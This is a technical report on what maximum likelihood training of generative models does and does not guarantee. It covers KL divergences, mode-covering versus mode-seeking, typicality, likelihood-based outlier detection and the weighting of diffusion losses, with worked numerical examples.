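# What maximum likelihood training of generative models leaves out

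## What maximum likelihood training asks of a model

A generative model is a probability distribution over some kind of object, such as texts, images or sound recordings, together with a procedure for drawing samples from it. Language models and image generators are familiar examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and a computer writes a reply by drawing a text from that distribution, usually after adjusting the probabilities. This report concerns models that are neural networks, which can have hundreds of billions of adjustable parameters or more. Training means choosing values for those parameters.

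For most such models, the first round of training uses maximum likelihood or a close relative of it. Developers collect a large set of examples and adjust the parameters to make the examples as probable as possible under the model. As the derivation below shows, this brings the model's distribution closer to the distribution of the data. Users often want other things too, such as plausible samples, true statements, a way to steer the output, or answers that people prefer. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives deep generative modelling two goals, realistic generation and controllable generation, but the training objective it sets up measures only the match between model and data.

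### From probable data to a divergence

Here p is the data distribution, from which the training examples are assumed to come, and q is the model's distribution. For text, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines p(x) as the relative frequency of a passage x among all passages of its length in the language. The derivation treats training examples as independent draws from p, which is an idealisation. A real corpus is a long stream of text that developers cut into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words), and two blocks from the same article are hardly independent.

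Given N training examples x₁, …, x_N, the likelihood of the model is the probability that it assigns to all of them together:

q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_N)

A product of so many small numbers is awkward to compute, so the first step is to take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters where they were. Dividing by N then gives the average log-likelihood. As N grows, this average approaches its expected value under the data distribution, Σ p(x) log q(x), where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, this quantity has the name cross-entropy:

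H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Maximising the average log-likelihood and minimising the cross-entropy are therefore the same task. The last step is to add and subtract log p(x) inside the sum, which splits it in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p||q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures their inherent unpredictability. It does not depend on the model's parameters, so training cannot change it. Training can reduce only KL(p||q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

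The divergence is not symmetric. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which the forward KL divergence has the target distribution in first place. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence KL(p||q). The reverse KL divergence is

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The forward direction is much more practical because training with it doesn't require computing p(x), which nobody can do for a real text or photograph. The only part of the forward divergence that depends on the model is an average of log q(x) over the data, which we can estimate from a sample. The logarithm also matters because, as Aboulalaâ notes, the logarithmic score is, up to rescaling, the only one that depends solely on the probability assigned to the example that occurred and is best, on average, only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

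It remains to show that q = p is the optimum. For every positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the data gives

−KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] ≤ 0

where the last step holds because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1 over the outputs that p can produce. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every x. With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the best possible result of maximum likelihood training is an exact copy of the data distribution.

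In practice, the data are finite and the model family does not contain the data distribution p. If the data are finite and the model is unrestricted, the optimum places all its probability on the training examples, as Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*. If the model is too limited to represent p, even unlimited data lead only to the member of the model family with the smallest forward divergence from p. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) observe in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* that most training objectives agree when the model family contains the data distribution and the data are plentiful. When the family does not contain it, different objectives can lead to very different models, and the forward divergence favours covering all of the data even if the model then also covers some things outside it.

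### Four continuations of one sentence

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", and 70 continue with Canberra, which is correct, 20 with Sydney, 8 with Melbourne and 2 with Perth. The table compares three models with these frequencies, which serve as p.

| Continuation | Data | Near copy | Even spread | Mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
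| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.852 | 0.879 | 1.386 | 1.403 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.534 | 0.551 |

For the near copy, the negative logarithms of the four probabilities are 0.511, 1.386, 2.303 and 2.996. Weighting them by the data frequencies gives a cross-entropy of 0.70 × 0.511 + 0.20 × 1.386 + 0.08 × 2.303 + 0.02 × 2.996 = 0.879. A perfect copy would reach 0.852, the entropy of the data. The difference between the two, 0.027 nats, is the divergence. Over the corpus of 100 sentences this comes to 2.7 nats, so the corpus is about 15 times more probable under a perfect copy than under the near copy.

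The model in the last column produces the correct capital in 97% of draws, yet its likelihood is lower than that of a model that picks one of the four cities at random. This is because 30 of the 100 sentences name another city, and each of them lowers its log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. The model with the highest likelihood names Sydney one time in five. A real language model has far more than five words of context, and it may do better in the middle of an encyclopaedia article than in casual chat. But within each context, likelihood is still highest when the model matches the frequencies in the corpus.

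### How different kinds of model apply the objective

The derivation assumed that one can compute q(x), which is hard for most flexible models. A neural network can easily score any output, but turning scores into probabilities requires dividing by the total over all possible outputs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Pham interprets much of the design of deep generative models as a response to this obstacle.

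Autoregressive models, which include most language models, avoid the large total by generating a sequence one token at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

q(x) = q(first token) × q(second token | first token) × …

At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Making 50,000 numbers add up to 1 is easy, so the likelihood can be computed exactly. The training loss is the sum of −log q over the tokens that came next in the text. For a whole text, KL(p||q) is likewise a sum over positions of the divergence between the true and modelled distributions of the next token, averaged over the beginnings of real texts.

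Normalising flows also have an exact likelihood. A flow generates an output x by passing simple random noise z through a chain of invertible transformations. It computes log q(x) by running the chain backwards, taking the log-density of the noise at the resulting z, and adding the logarithm of the factor by which the backward chain stretches or shrinks volume near x. Requiring every layer to be invertible rules out many otherwise attractive networks.

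Variational autoencoders work with a lower bound. The model first draws a latent variable z, an unobserved internal variable, from a simple distribution π(z), and then a network called the decoder turns z into an output. The probability of x is an average over every z that might have produced it, and for an expressive decoder nobody can compute that average. Training therefore adds a second network, the encoder, which supplies a distribution r(z|x) over the latent values likely to lie behind x. The bound is

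log q(x) ≥ average over r(z|x) of log q(x|z) − KL(r(z|x)||π(z))

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the gap between the two sides is a divergence between the encoder's distribution over z and the one the decoder implies. So the loss of a variational autoencoder can fall either because q moved closer to p or because the encoder improved while q stayed the same.

Diffusion models, the standard technique for image generation, work by removing noise step by step. During training, developers add random noise of varying strength to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise. The loss is a weighted average of the squared prediction error across noise levels. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this loss gives a bound on the log-likelihood that is tight only for particular weights, but that other weights share the same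 optimum. The choice of weights therefore affects which errors remain in an imperfect model, though it would make no difference to a perfect one.

Generative adversarial networks are not part of this family. A generator network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, and neither network computes the probability of an output.

### What a small divergence guarantees

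An exact copy of p shares every statistical property of the outputs in p. The interesting case is a model that is close to p without being equal to it, and for this case there is a general theorem. Take any quantity f that depends on the output alone and lies between 0 and 1. It might be 1 if a text contains an insult and 0 otherwise, or a mark for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages of f under p and under q can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in turn:

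|average of f under p − average of f under q| ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2)

Pinsker presented the first bound of this kind in 1964, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), and others have sharpened it since. The bound is useful because it covers every such f at once, including those nobody considered during training. In the Australian example, it is fairly close to the actual error. The near copy has a divergence of 0.027 nats, so no average can be off by more than 0.116, and the frequency of Canberra is off by 0.10.

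The guarantee weakens as outputs get longer, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. Suppose a language model has an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token. This is a good fit by ordinary standards, since it raises the perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) by only 1%. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the total divergence is 10 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two averages to √5, or about 2.24. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The bound therefore stops being informative at 200 tokens, where the total divergence reaches 2 nats. For the bound to guarantee that no average is off by more than 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, the total divergence could be at most 0.0002 nats, or two ten-millionths of a nat per token.

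For large divergences, one alternative is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends from 2 nats upwards. Its upper bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), never reaches 1, but at 10 nats it is 0.99998, which is too weak to rescue the guarantee.

No inequality of this kind can do much better, since some models with a divergence of a few nats produce almost nothing but bad samples. Theis and colleagues, following an earlier argument by van den Oord and Dambre, describe a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a very good image model and 99% from pure noise. The mixture gives every image at least one hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands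 of nats. The same construction applies to text, where a model with a divergence of 10 nats can produce a proper text about once in 22,000 draws and gibberish the rest of the time.

I don't expect training to produce such a mixture, and the construction is no evidence that it does. It proves only that a low loss by itself does not rule out very bad samples. Confidence in the samples has to come from looking at them or from knowing how networks behave when they are nearly right. Theis and colleagues also note that the mixture would fill in the missing part of a real photograph almost as well as the original model. The noise component is so unlikely to have produced the real pixels that it has almost no effect on the result.

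Pinsker's inequality is also hard to use because developers do not know the divergence. During training they measure the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the divergence and the entropy of the data, and the entropy of natural text or photographs is unknown. They can therefore tell which of two models is closer to the data, but they can only estimate how close either one is.

### Three ways for a wanted property to escape

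Maximum likelihood can fail to deliver a property for three different reasons.

The data itself may lack the property, in which case even a perfect copy of p would lack it. If a fifth of the sentences in the corpus name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a fifth of the ideal model's draws will too. Pinsker's inequality is a disadvantage to the user here, because a smaller divergence guarantees that the model repeats the mistake at closer to its original frequency. As Aboulalaâ writes, high probability means "typical, not correct". The training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in the corpus, and no term in it depends on which city is actually the capital.

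A model can also fail to learn a property that is present in the data. Suppose every recipe in a large collection uses only the ingredients it lists, but a model trained on the collection breaks this rule in one recipe out of twenty, for example by adding an unlisted egg. A cook would notice at once, but the error can lower the log-likelihood of a recipe by as little as −log 0.95, which is about 0.05 nats, or 0.0001 nats per token if the recipe has 500 tokens. More training would in principle remove the error, since the optimum is free of it. But model capacity and data are limited, and there may be many larger gains in likelihood to make first, in details of spelling and style that don't matter to a cook.

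Finally, the objective may not measure the property at all, because two models can differ in it while assigning the same probability to every output. For example, two programs might generate portraits from a row of sliders, each set independently at random from the same bell curve. In the first program, one slider controls the age of the face and another controls the smile. The second program rotates the slider settings before using them, so every slider changes age, smile and lighting together. The rotated settings are still independent draws from the same bell curve, so both programs produce every portrait with the same probability. Their likelihoods are equal on any set of photographs, however large, but only the first program is convenient for a user who wants to make a face look older. Pinsker's inequality does not apply even when the divergence is zero, because the usefulness of a slider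 is not a function of the finished portrait.

The sorting applies to particular failures rather than whole topics, since falsehood, for instance, can arise in more than one way. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be copying an error in its corpus, and a closer fit to that corpus will preserve the error. But if a model gives the wrong telephone number for a shop when every page in the corpus has the right one, it has fitted its data badly, and the corpus needs no correction.

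## How the objective ranks a model's errors

A model that cannot match the data exactly may leave out things that occur in the data, as a portrait generator does if it never draws glasses, or add things that do not occur, such as a third eye. The forward divergence penalizes these two errors very differently, so it influences which of them a trained model makes.

### The price of adding and the price of leaving out

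Suppose a model spends a share ε of its probability on implausible outputs and divides the rest among the real ones in exactly the right proportions. Then q(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) for every real x, and the divergence is

KL(p||q) = −log(1 − ε)

A model that otherwise matches the data distribution loses 0.01 nats of average log-likelihood if 1% of its samples are implausible, 0.69 nats if half are, and 4.61 nats if 99% are. The penalty depends only on how much probability the model takes away from real outputs, so slightly blurred faces are penalized as much as the same share of pure static. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov et al., 2019) makes the same point, that the criterion measures how much probability leaves the training data but not where it goes.

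Leaving something out can increase the divergence far more. If 1% of the photographs in a collection show cats, and the model gives cat photographs a total probability of δ, they contribute 0.01 × log(0.01/δ) to the divergence. For a δ of one in a million this is 0.09 nats, which is modest, but the term grows without limit as δ approaches zero. A model that gives one training example a probability of exactly zero has a likelihood of zero on the whole training set, however well it fits everything else.

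The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), swaps the two penalties. It is infinite if the model gives any probability to outputs that never occur in the data. But if a model reproduces a share π of the data perfectly and never produces the rest, then q(x) = p(x)/π for the outputs it does produce, so KL(q||p) = −log π. A model that never produces 99% of the data has a reverse divergence of 4.61 nats, the same as the forward divergence of a model that matches the data 1% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that never occur in it. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the −log π formula to explain why some video generators settle on a few dominant patterns.

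A peak of a distribution is called a mode, so minimising the forward divergence is called mode-covering and minimising the reverse divergence is called mode-seeking. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models with rewards, says that under the reverse divergence a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". That is true of the individual terms for the dropped outputs, since an output with q(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum. The total still rises by −log π, because the probability of the dropped outputs moves to the remaining ones, which become too frequent.

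### One Gaussian for two humps

For example, suppose half of the data come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v. The data form two well-separated humps. The model is a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², which always has exactly one hump.

The average of (x − μ)² over the data is 10 + μ². The variance within each hump contributes 1, the distance of each hump from zero contributes 9, and a shift of the mean away from zero adds μ². The average log-likelihood is therefore

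−½ log(2πσ²) − (10 + μ²)/(2σ²)

Any μ other than zero lowers the log-likelihood. With μ = 0, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = 10. The maximum likelihood fit is therefore N(0, 10), which has the same mean and variance as the data and a standard deviation of 3.16. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the data lie. Its density is highest at 0, the middle of the gap, where the data are 45 times less dense than at the top of either hump.

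The alternative is to fit one hump well. The table compares the two choices under the two Kullback–Leibler divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the equal mixture of p and q. It is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| | Wide fit, N(0, 10) | One hump, N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.46 | 8.31 |
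| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Samples between −1 and 1 | 25% | 2.3% |
| Samples below 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

The one-hump model does very badly under the forward divergence, because each point in the left hump adds about 18 nats more loss than a point in the right one. Under the reverse divergence, it scores best. Its score of 0.69 is log 2, the penalty for ignoring half the data, and its mirror image, N(−3, 1), gets the same score.

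Here the Jensen–Shannon divergence favours the wide fit, although people often describe it as mode-seeking, and in a two-dimensional example by Theis and colleagues it does fit one cluster well and ignore the rest. The outcome depends on how far apart the humps are. With humps at −6 and 6, it favours the one-hump fit, whose divergence stays at 0.22, over the maximum likelihood fit, whose divergence is 0.30. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) fitted one Gaussian to a different mixture and found that the Jensen–Shannon result fell between those of the forward and reverse divergences. The best mean was 1.01 for the forward divergence, 1.31 for Jensen–Shannon and 1.58 for the reverse, with standard deviations of 1.83, 1.75 and 1.63.

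The better fit depends on the use. Data compression assigns short codes to probable inputs, so a compressor built on N(3, 1) would need about 26 extra bits for every value from the left hump. Theis and colleagues note that compression requires adequate probability for every plausible image, whereas filling a hole in a photograph may require only one plausible patch.

### Good scores with bad samples, and bad scores with good ones

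The previous section's mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise can also lose at most 4.61 nats. Image models are usually scored in bits per colour value, where lower is better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the noise worsens the score by at most 0.0022 bits. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a reduced version of Glow, a normalising flow, that scored 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The full version scored 3.35. Diluting the full version with 99% noise would bring its score to 3.352 at worst. That is still much better than the reduced version's score, even though the reduced version draws decent pictures and 99% of the diluted model's samples would be static.

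Theis and colleagues also replace the static in the 99% with training images that have a little invisible noise added. Any model then produces convincing images almost every time, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. A viewer can therefore learn little about a model's likelihood from its samples.

In the extreme case, the mixture contains only a lookup table that picks a stored photograph and adds a little noise. Its samples are as good as photographs, but its likelihood on new photographs is very low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 15% in a typical colour value. A difference of that size lowers the log-likelihood by roughly 110 nats per colour value, and each photograph has 3,072 colour values.

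These cases might suggest that something is wrong with likelihood as a measure. But the noisy mixture can still fill in a damaged photograph, as the previous section mentioned, and it can classify one for the same reason. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the good component in its answer about a photograph x is

α = 1/(1 + 99 × noise(x)/good(x))

Uniform static needs 8 bits per colour value and the reduced Glow, the good component, needs 3.46, a saving of about 13,900 bits over the whole photograph. The 99 to 1 odds in favour of noise offset fewer than 7 of those bits, so the good component accounts for almost all of the probability that the mixture assigns to the photograph. This doesn't help a user who only wants samples, because about 99 in 100 of them will be noise.

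### Huszár's argument for the reverse divergence

Huszár (2015) argues in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that, if only samples matter, the reverse divergence is the objective that corresponds to a viewer's judgement. He starts from how researchers check a generative model, which is by drawing samples and looking at them, and he relies on three premises.

He assumes that the perceived quality of a sample depends on how surprising it is to the observer, measured by −log of the probability that the observer's own expectations give it. He further assumes that the observer has seen enough of the world for those expectations to match the data distribution p. A model that pleases the observer should then minimise the average surprise of its own samples:

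−Σ q(x) log p(x)

This is the cross-entropy with p and q exchanged. Minimizing it alone yields a model that always produces the single most probable output. To encourage diversity, Huszár subtracts the entropy of q, which gives exactly KL(q||p).

Unlike the other two premises, the premise about diversity, expressed by the entropy term, is the designer's requirement, because a person who sees one caption or picture at a time cannot tell that the model never produces the others. People's expectations may also be less accurate than assumed. A wrong telephone number may look natural to a reader, and most people don't know how often a given texture occurs in photographs.

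The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), can't be used directly for training because computing it requires log p(x) at the model's own outputs, and developers have only a finite set of examples from p. If they treat those examples as the whole distribution, every new output has probability zero, and the divergence is infinite for any model that does more than repeat the examples. Huszár therefore calls the reverse divergence an idealised measure and proposes using adversarial training to approximate a family of Jensen–Shannon divergences that ranges from the forward divergence to the reverse.

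Developers can minimise the reverse divergence when the target is itself a model. Zhang and colleagues work on distillation, in which a fast "student" generator that makes a video in 4 steps learns from a slow "teacher" that needs 50. Developers can compute the direction in which the teacher's log-density increases for any video the student makes, and this is enough to minimise the reverse divergence. The standard method of this kind tends to produce oversaturated colours, weak motion and clips that resemble each other, which they attribute in part to mode-seeking. Similarly, in training on rewards, the reward defines how probable each answer should be, up to a constant, but nobody has samples from that ideal distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason such training uses the reverse divergence, even though the forward one would keep more variety. The choice of divergence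 therefore depends largely on whether developers have examples from the target distribution or only a way to score the model's outputs.

### The most probable output and the typical one

Huszár's weakest premise is the one about surprise. Consider a computer program that simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of −511 nats. A sequence with the expected 600 heads has a log-probability of −673 nats, making it about 10⁷⁰ times less probable. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would rightly suspect a bug, since the chance of it is about 10⁻²²². Each sequence with around 600 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that the program almost always produces one. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) begins the argument that probability is a poor measure of realism with the same observation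 about an almost fair coin.

Information theory describes the ordinary sequences with the typical set. A sequence of n tosses belongs to it if

|−(1/n) log p(x) − H| < δ

where H is the entropy of one toss, here 0.673 nats, and δ is a small tolerance. As n grows, the probability that a random sequence belongs to the typical set approaches 1, for any tolerance above zero. The all-heads sequence has a value of 0.511 in place of 0.673, so for a reasonably small tolerance it lies outside.

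*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. These images were blurry or cartoon-like, although the training sets contained no cartoons, and images that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher density. Images with little detail resemble the run of heads because there are few of them and each is easy to predict.

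This is a problem for Huszár's account of how a person judges a single sample, since an observer who rated outputs by surprise alone would prefer 1,000 heads to any real sequence. It doesn't affect the reverse divergence as an objective, because the entropy term makes q = p the only optimum. A model at that optimum produces runs of heads exactly as rarely as the coin does.

Theis shows that replacing "as probable as possible" with "as typical as possible" also fails. If the coin is fair, every sequence has the same probability, so the typical set contains all of them, including the one with only heads. For Gaussian noise with many dimensions, typicality constrains little more than the length of the vector. An image with the right contrast could satisfy it even if it looked nothing like noise.

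His own proposal adds a correction for complexity:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

Here P is the distribution that x should have come from, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A high U means that x is unrealistic. For 1,000 heads, −log₂ P is 737 bits, but a program of a few dozen bits can print them, so U is around 700. For an ordinary sequence, −log₂ P is 971 bits and no much shorter program can print it, so U is close to zero. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the formula is useful mainly as a standard for judging practical measures, such as one based on compressed file size.

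### Likelihood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have long hoped to use generative models to detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data, but well-known experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this can fail. If a classifier has learned from photographs of animals and vehicles, a density model trained on the same photographs would flag inputs to which it gives low density, and the system could then refuse to classify them. The typical set also gives a reason to doubt this method.

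"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports that Glow, a flow model, assigned much higher probability to SVHN photographs of house numbers than to new images from CIFAR-10, the dataset of animals and vehicles it was trained on. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per colour value and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where a lower score means higher probability. The difference is about 2,300 nats over a whole image. Images of one uniform colour scored lowest, at 0.589 bits. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows did not help. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

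Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to variance. Both collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they sit inside the region that the photographs occupy. Making the images in either collection greyer raised their likelihood, which supports this explanation.

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) have since reported evidence against that explanation. They added very faint noise to the house numbers, which raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. If variance were the cause, the noisy house numbers should still have ranked above the photographs, but they ranked below them.

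Their alternative is that deep networks give high density to simple images in general, even within one dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density each model assigned and by compressed file size, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for an autoregressive model called PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. Then they retrained some of the models on only the lowest-density image in the training set, so the training data contained no simple images. Glow still ranked the test images almost as before, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. Another autoregressive model, iGPT, reached 0.94 and 0.96, but PixelCNN++ reached only 0.13.

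A model retrained on one cluttered photograph has no data that would favour a plain background, so at least in Glow and iGPT the order seems to come mostly from the network and the way it trains. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why. Other explanations surveyed in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) include the typical set, errors in the estimated density, and low-level features that different collections share. More than one of these may be correct. The failure may also be less common outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain its rarity in tables of measurements.

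Even a perfect density model is not necessarily a good outlier detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which the familiar data follow N(0, 1) and the outliers N(2, 1). The correct model assigns lower density to values further from zero in either direction. Given one familiar value and one outlier, it assigns the outlier the lower density 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred on −10, does so 92% of the time, because its density falls steadily to the right over the range of the data, and the outliers happen to lie to the right. The paper also reports a case with real features in which detection improved steadily as the density model got worse. A detector has to compare familiar data with the alternatives that might turn up, and the likelihood of the training data contains no information about those alternatives.

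A density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is highest near zero. If we record y = e^(−x) instead of x, the same data have a uniform density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not change under such a transformation, so this problem does not affect training, but it does affect any threshold on the density of a single input.

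Most remedies correct the raw score. Established ones include dividing by the likelihood under a second model, penalising disagreement among several models, and subtracting a measure of image complexity, according to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Such corrections can improve detection, but when Lu and colleagues corrected for file size, the order from simple to complex stayed largely intact. Newer methods use more than a single number. *The Signal in the Noise* uses the model to map an input back to noise, then tests whether the result fits the noise distribution that the model assumes.

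Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles stored familiar examples, then measures the likelihood of the result. Familiar inputs then receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones again. The method still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored examples and little from what the flow has learned about images.

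### Whether a flexible model escapes the choice

One objection to the two-hump example is that a single Gaussian is too rigid to fit the data, while a mixture of two Gaussians would have fitted them perfectly under all three divergences. Modern networks have billions of parameters, so the choice of divergence may no longer matter. Huszár stresses that both Kullback–Leibler divergences lead to q = p when the model is flexible enough and the data are plentiful. Lucas and colleagues agree that a separate check on the samples would be redundant under those conditions, because any probability the model puts on bad outputs is taken away from good ones.

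The objection also partly applies to models that are close but not exact. If q(x) differs from p(x) by a small percentage for every output, the two divergences are almost equal, because both are about half the average squared relative error. With errors of 10% everywhere, each is around 0.005 nats.

But the average can be low even when some ratios are far from 1. The recipe model from the previous section, which occasionally adds an unlisted egg, can have a forward divergence as low as 0.05 nats, but its reverse divergence is infinite. A model that never produces one twentieth of the real recipes, and is otherwise perfect, has a reverse divergence of 0.05 nats and an infinite forward divergence. A cook would notice the unlisted egg at once, but would have to read a great many recipes to notice that some were missing.

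*TMPO* offers Pinsker's inequality as a guarantee of diversity because the inequality limits how much probability any mode can lose. At a KL divergence of 0.05 nats, the limit is 0.16, so the inequality alone does not rule out losing all of a mode that holds a tenth of the data. The guarantee is even weaker for long texts, as explained in the previous section.

Finite data create a further problem that adding parameters does not solve. To produce anything new, a model must give probability to outputs outside its training set, but as Lucas and colleagues point out, the likelihood of the training data does not determine which ones. That depends on the architecture and the regularisation. The single-image experiments of Lu and colleagues show how strongly the choice of network can affect the way it handles unseen data.

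Flexibility also does not guarantee that training finds the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a language model that is rewarded for each valid answer. Ideally, training would restrict the original model to valid answers and leave their relative frequencies unchanged. This requires the network to get the probabilities right at every point where valid answers diverge, whereas it can repeat one valid answer just by making one token likely at each position. The paper predicts that training will drift towards repeating one answer when the reward is strong compared with the penalty for departing from the original model.

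## Why image generators need guidance or further training

Developers of image diffusion models usually depart from maximum likelihood in both training and sampling. They weight the noise levels differently than the likelihood bound does during training, then alter the model's predictions during sampling with a technique called guidance. Some researchers have also tried to replace guidance with further training on a different loss. None of these changes adds images to the training set, so if they improve the samples, the problem was probably in how the model fit the data rather than in the data itself.

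### How researchers score a set of images

Most of the evidence comes in the form of the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers typically generate 50,000 images, pass them and a set of real images through a classifier network called Inception, and record the network's internal features for each image. They fit one Gaussian to the features of the generated images and another to those of the real images, then measure the distance between the two. With a single feature of mean m and standard deviation s, the distance would be

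(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version uses many features and also compares the correlations between them. Lower is better.

FID compares only means and covariances, so it can miss serious faults. The wide Gaussian from the previous section has the same mean and variance as its two-humped data, so its Fréchet distance on the raw values is zero, even though many of its samples fall in the gap between the humps. The Gaussian that fits one hump well scores worse, at 13.7.

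FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) lists two versions of an earlier model that generates images of 128 by 128 pixels. The second version has a better FID than the first when measured against the training images (1.91 against 2.26), but a worse one when measured against separate evaluation images (3.23 against 2.88). The mix of classes also matters, and Zheng and colleagues found it crucial to generate exactly the same number of images for each class when measuring FID on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

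### Changing the weights on the noise levels

A noisy training image has the form αx + σε, where x is the clean image and ε is the noise that the network learns to predict. The quantity λ = log(α²/σ²) is high for a nearly clean image and low for one that is almost pure noise. Kingma and Gao show that the common diffusion losses all have the form

½ ∫ w(λ) × (average squared prediction error at λ) dλ

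and differ only in the weighting w. The likelihood bound has w = 1 everywhere. One of the most popular losses has weights proportional to 2/(r + 1/r), where r = α/σ. This equals 1 when image and noise are equally strong, but only 0.02 when the image is a hundred times stronger. The popular loss therefore puts little weight on removing the last faint traces of noise. Those traces matter for likelihood, which depends on the exact value of every pixel, but a viewer hardly sees them.

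Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, tested the effect of restoring the likelihood weights. They proved that, with these weights, the loss is an upper bound on the forward divergence, apart from a fixed term. They trained models on two sets of small images, with two noise processes and two network depths. In all eight comparisons, their full method improved the likelihood and worsened the FID. For one CIFAR-10 model, the negative log-likelihood fell from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per colour value, a log-likelihood gain of about 450 nats per image, while the FID rose from 3.98 to 6.03.

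The likelihood weights may not make pictures look worse. Song and colleagues report no obvious difference in visual quality, so the FID may reflect a difference that viewers don't notice. The likelihood weights also make the training loss vary much more from one step to the next. On ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, one model's FID rose from 8.34 to 17.75 with the new weights alone, then dropped to 11.15 when they chose noise levels in a way that reduced this variation. At least part of the increase therefore came from less efficient training rather than from the objective.

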